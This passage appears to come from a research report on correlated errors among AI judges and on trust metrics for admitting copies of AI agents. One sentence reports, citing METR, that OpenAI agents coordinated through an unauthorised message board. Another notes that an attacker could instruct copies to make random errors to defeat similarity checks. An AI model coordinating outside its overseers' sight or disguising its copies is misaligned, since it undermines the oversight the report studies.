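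Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best single judge | Predicted accuracy if judges voted independently |
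|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Even unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI question, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges.

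Some of these questions have no clear answer. Kohli took as correct the majority view of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed. Human judges were not fully independent either, but ten of them were worth about four to six independent judges, roughly twice as many as the nine models were worth.

Choosing judges from different companies did not restore independence either. On MNLI, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39 across model families and about 0.44 within them. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The nine judges were all different models, so identical copies with identical instructions would probably share even more errors.

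Kim, Garg and colleagues studied many more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). For each pair, they counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
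| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also raise the figures, since good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. The 60 per cent is a rate of agreement, so it cannot be used as r in the formula.

When two models came from the same company, their rate of agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points higher on Helm. Sharing a basic architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face data. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

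Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A metric that counted each developer once would have treated the models as two independent sources.

Shared errors can also harm honest newcomers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of them may have been poor candidates, but anyone the models undervalued would have had little chance of a second opinion.

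### Similar models give one another better marks

When a model judges an answer by what it believes to be true, it approves any mistake that it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this leads judges to favour similar models. They measured similarity as:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

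The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. For example, if two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right, their expected agreement is about 65 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their similarity is about 0.71. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. This was partly because more accurate models deserved higher marks, but similarity and marks were still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65, after controlling for accuracy.

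One judge, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, answering 51 per cent correctly compared with 41 per cent for the small Qwen model.

In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models from different developers made more similar mistakes. If this continues, more accurate models will not necessarily be more independent judges. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and does not show what causes the similarity.

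Shared errors reduce the value of a vouch. Suppose an agent answers 10 per cent of four-option questions wrongly, and a second agent with the same accuracy approves an answer if it reaches the same one. If their errors are independent, only about 0.4 per cent of approved answers are wrong. If the second agent is a copy that repeats 60 per cent of the first one's errors and gets the other 40 per cent right, 6.5 per cent of approved answers are wrong, so the copy's approval removes only about a third of the risk.

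### Do models favour their own answers?

A judge might also prefer its own answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as their style. Researchers testing for this have to separate favouritism from quality, because a good model's answers may deserve the high rank it gives them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons can fail to separate the two.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgements. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias, so most of the bias does not depend on names.

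*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also reports self-preference in all the models tested, which can process images as well as text. The effect was weak in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Among models based on Qwen, nine of 12 pairings showed a preference for the related model.

Other studies found no such preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) allowed for differences in quality and detected no favouritism towards any of three model families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong sign that leading models were more lenient towards their own families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge rated its own family slightly lower than the other judges did.

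The effect therefore seems to vary with the task, the model and how researchers measure it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends checking an AI judge's reliability on the particular task before using it. A judge that shows no favouritism can still miss errors it shares with the model it is judging.

### What the trust-metric limits mean for copies

The limits on Advogato, PageRank and SybilLimit do not depend on whether an identity belongs to a person or an AI agent. But their designers had fake accounts in mind, so applying the limits to copies of an AI system is an inference.

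Suppose that in the example graph, M is a flawed AI agent, the 1,000 Sybils are its copies, and D is a person who tried M, missed the flaw and vouched for it. D's mistaken approval acts as an attack edge. With the capacities used earlier, Advogato's method would accept M and only one of its copies, however many there were.

One person's mistake is unlikely to be the only one. A human attacker usually has to deceive each new victim separately, but a model that makes a good first impression on D will probably make the same impression on others. If 500 members each try a different copy and vouch for it, they create 500 attack edges. If each member can pass on three units of trust, up to 1,500 copies could get in without any attempt to deceive.

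**A flow limit therefore restrains copies as a group only if all the copies share one capacity.** A metric could send every outside vouch for any copy through a single pipe with a capacity of, say, 10, like the pipe inside each Advogato account but shared by the whole AI system. The metric could then accept at most 10 copies, whether 500 or 500,000 people vouch for them.

Random-walk metrics have the same problem if many honest members approve a copy. With a stopping probability of 0.15, Ruderman's limit on PageRank doesn't restrict the copies' rank at all if the members who vouched for them had at least 15 per cent of all rank beforehand. SybilLimit's simulations tested at most one attack edge for every ten honest users, and a popular AI system could easily receive more approvals than that.

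If 10,000 people use honest copies of one system, a shared capacity of 10 also shuts out nearly all of those copies. Where the aim is to collect opinions, a site could instead admit every copy but limit the combined weight of their ratings. If the correlation between ratings is 0.5, the formula suggests a combined weight of about two independent ratings.

Both approaches require the site to know which agents run on which system. An agent's owner could name the wrong model, and even an honest label might not show that two models are closely related. A site could give agents the same test questions and group those that make similar mistakes, as CAPA does. But an attacker could make the copies seem less alike by instructing each one to make some random errors.

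### Would different prompts or tools make copies more independent?

Adding random error to each copy's ratings makes the copies look more independent but doesn't improve their combined judgement. In the earlier example, each rating had a shared error variance of 50 and a random one of 50. Raising the random part to 450 lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises the effective number for 1,000 copies from 2 to about 10. But the average still has an error variance of about 50, because the error variance of each rating has risen from 100 to 500. A higher effective number is an improvement only if the individual ratings stay about as accurate.

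Giving each copy different instructions might reduce the errors they share, but the evidence so far is discouraging, though indirect. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and increased the randomness of the answers, and the nine judges were still worth about 2.2 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.9. Each test made the same change for all nine judges, so the results do not show what happens when their instructions differ.

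*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for online shopping data, comes closer to this question. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and a new prompt added little compared with a new model family. By the formula, 21 configurations would be worth 1.8 independent judges at a correlation of 0.53 and 2.7 at 0.34.

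The panel in *SynthAVE* was still more accurate than any of its members. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, but finding that judge required knowing the correct answers. A group of similar judges can therefore be useful, though it is worth far less than its size suggests.

Tools seem more promising than prompts because they can supply evidence that does not come from the model's weights. A copy that runs a supplier's software and measures how often it fails learns something that another copy could not work out from the description alone. This advantage would disappear if all the copies relied on the same faulty test or database. This is an inference from how shared errors arise, and none of the experiments above tested it.

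Running copies separately does not guarantee independence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised.

### Harmless copies and dangerous ones

Most copies of a widely used AI system are not trying to deceive anyone, whereas the theory of Sybil attacks assumes that the attacker's identities will do whatever causes the most damage. The limits still hold for harmless copies, but they may exclude useful members for no benefit.

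Similarity can even be an advantage, because a site can learn a good deal about 1,000 copies by testing one carefully, whereas it would have to examine 1,000 people individually. The tests are less informative about copies with different instructions or tools, and one principal may use its copies honestly while another uses them to cheat. Any flaw that the tests miss will be present in every copy.

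Limiting the number of accepted copies does not limit the harm each can do. Ten copies that can only post reviews may be less dangerous than one that can make payments from a company's bank account. When an agent handles money, limiting the amount at risk, as AgentValve does, addresses the harm more directly.

Such a limit would also need to apply to all copies of the system combined. Suppose buyers risk $10 with each of 1,000 copies, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of failing and losing the money. The expected loss is $100 whether the failures are independent or shared. If they are independent, the total loss will almost never exceed $250. If one flaw makes all the copies fail together, the buyers usually lose nothing, but one time in a hundred they lose the full $10,000.
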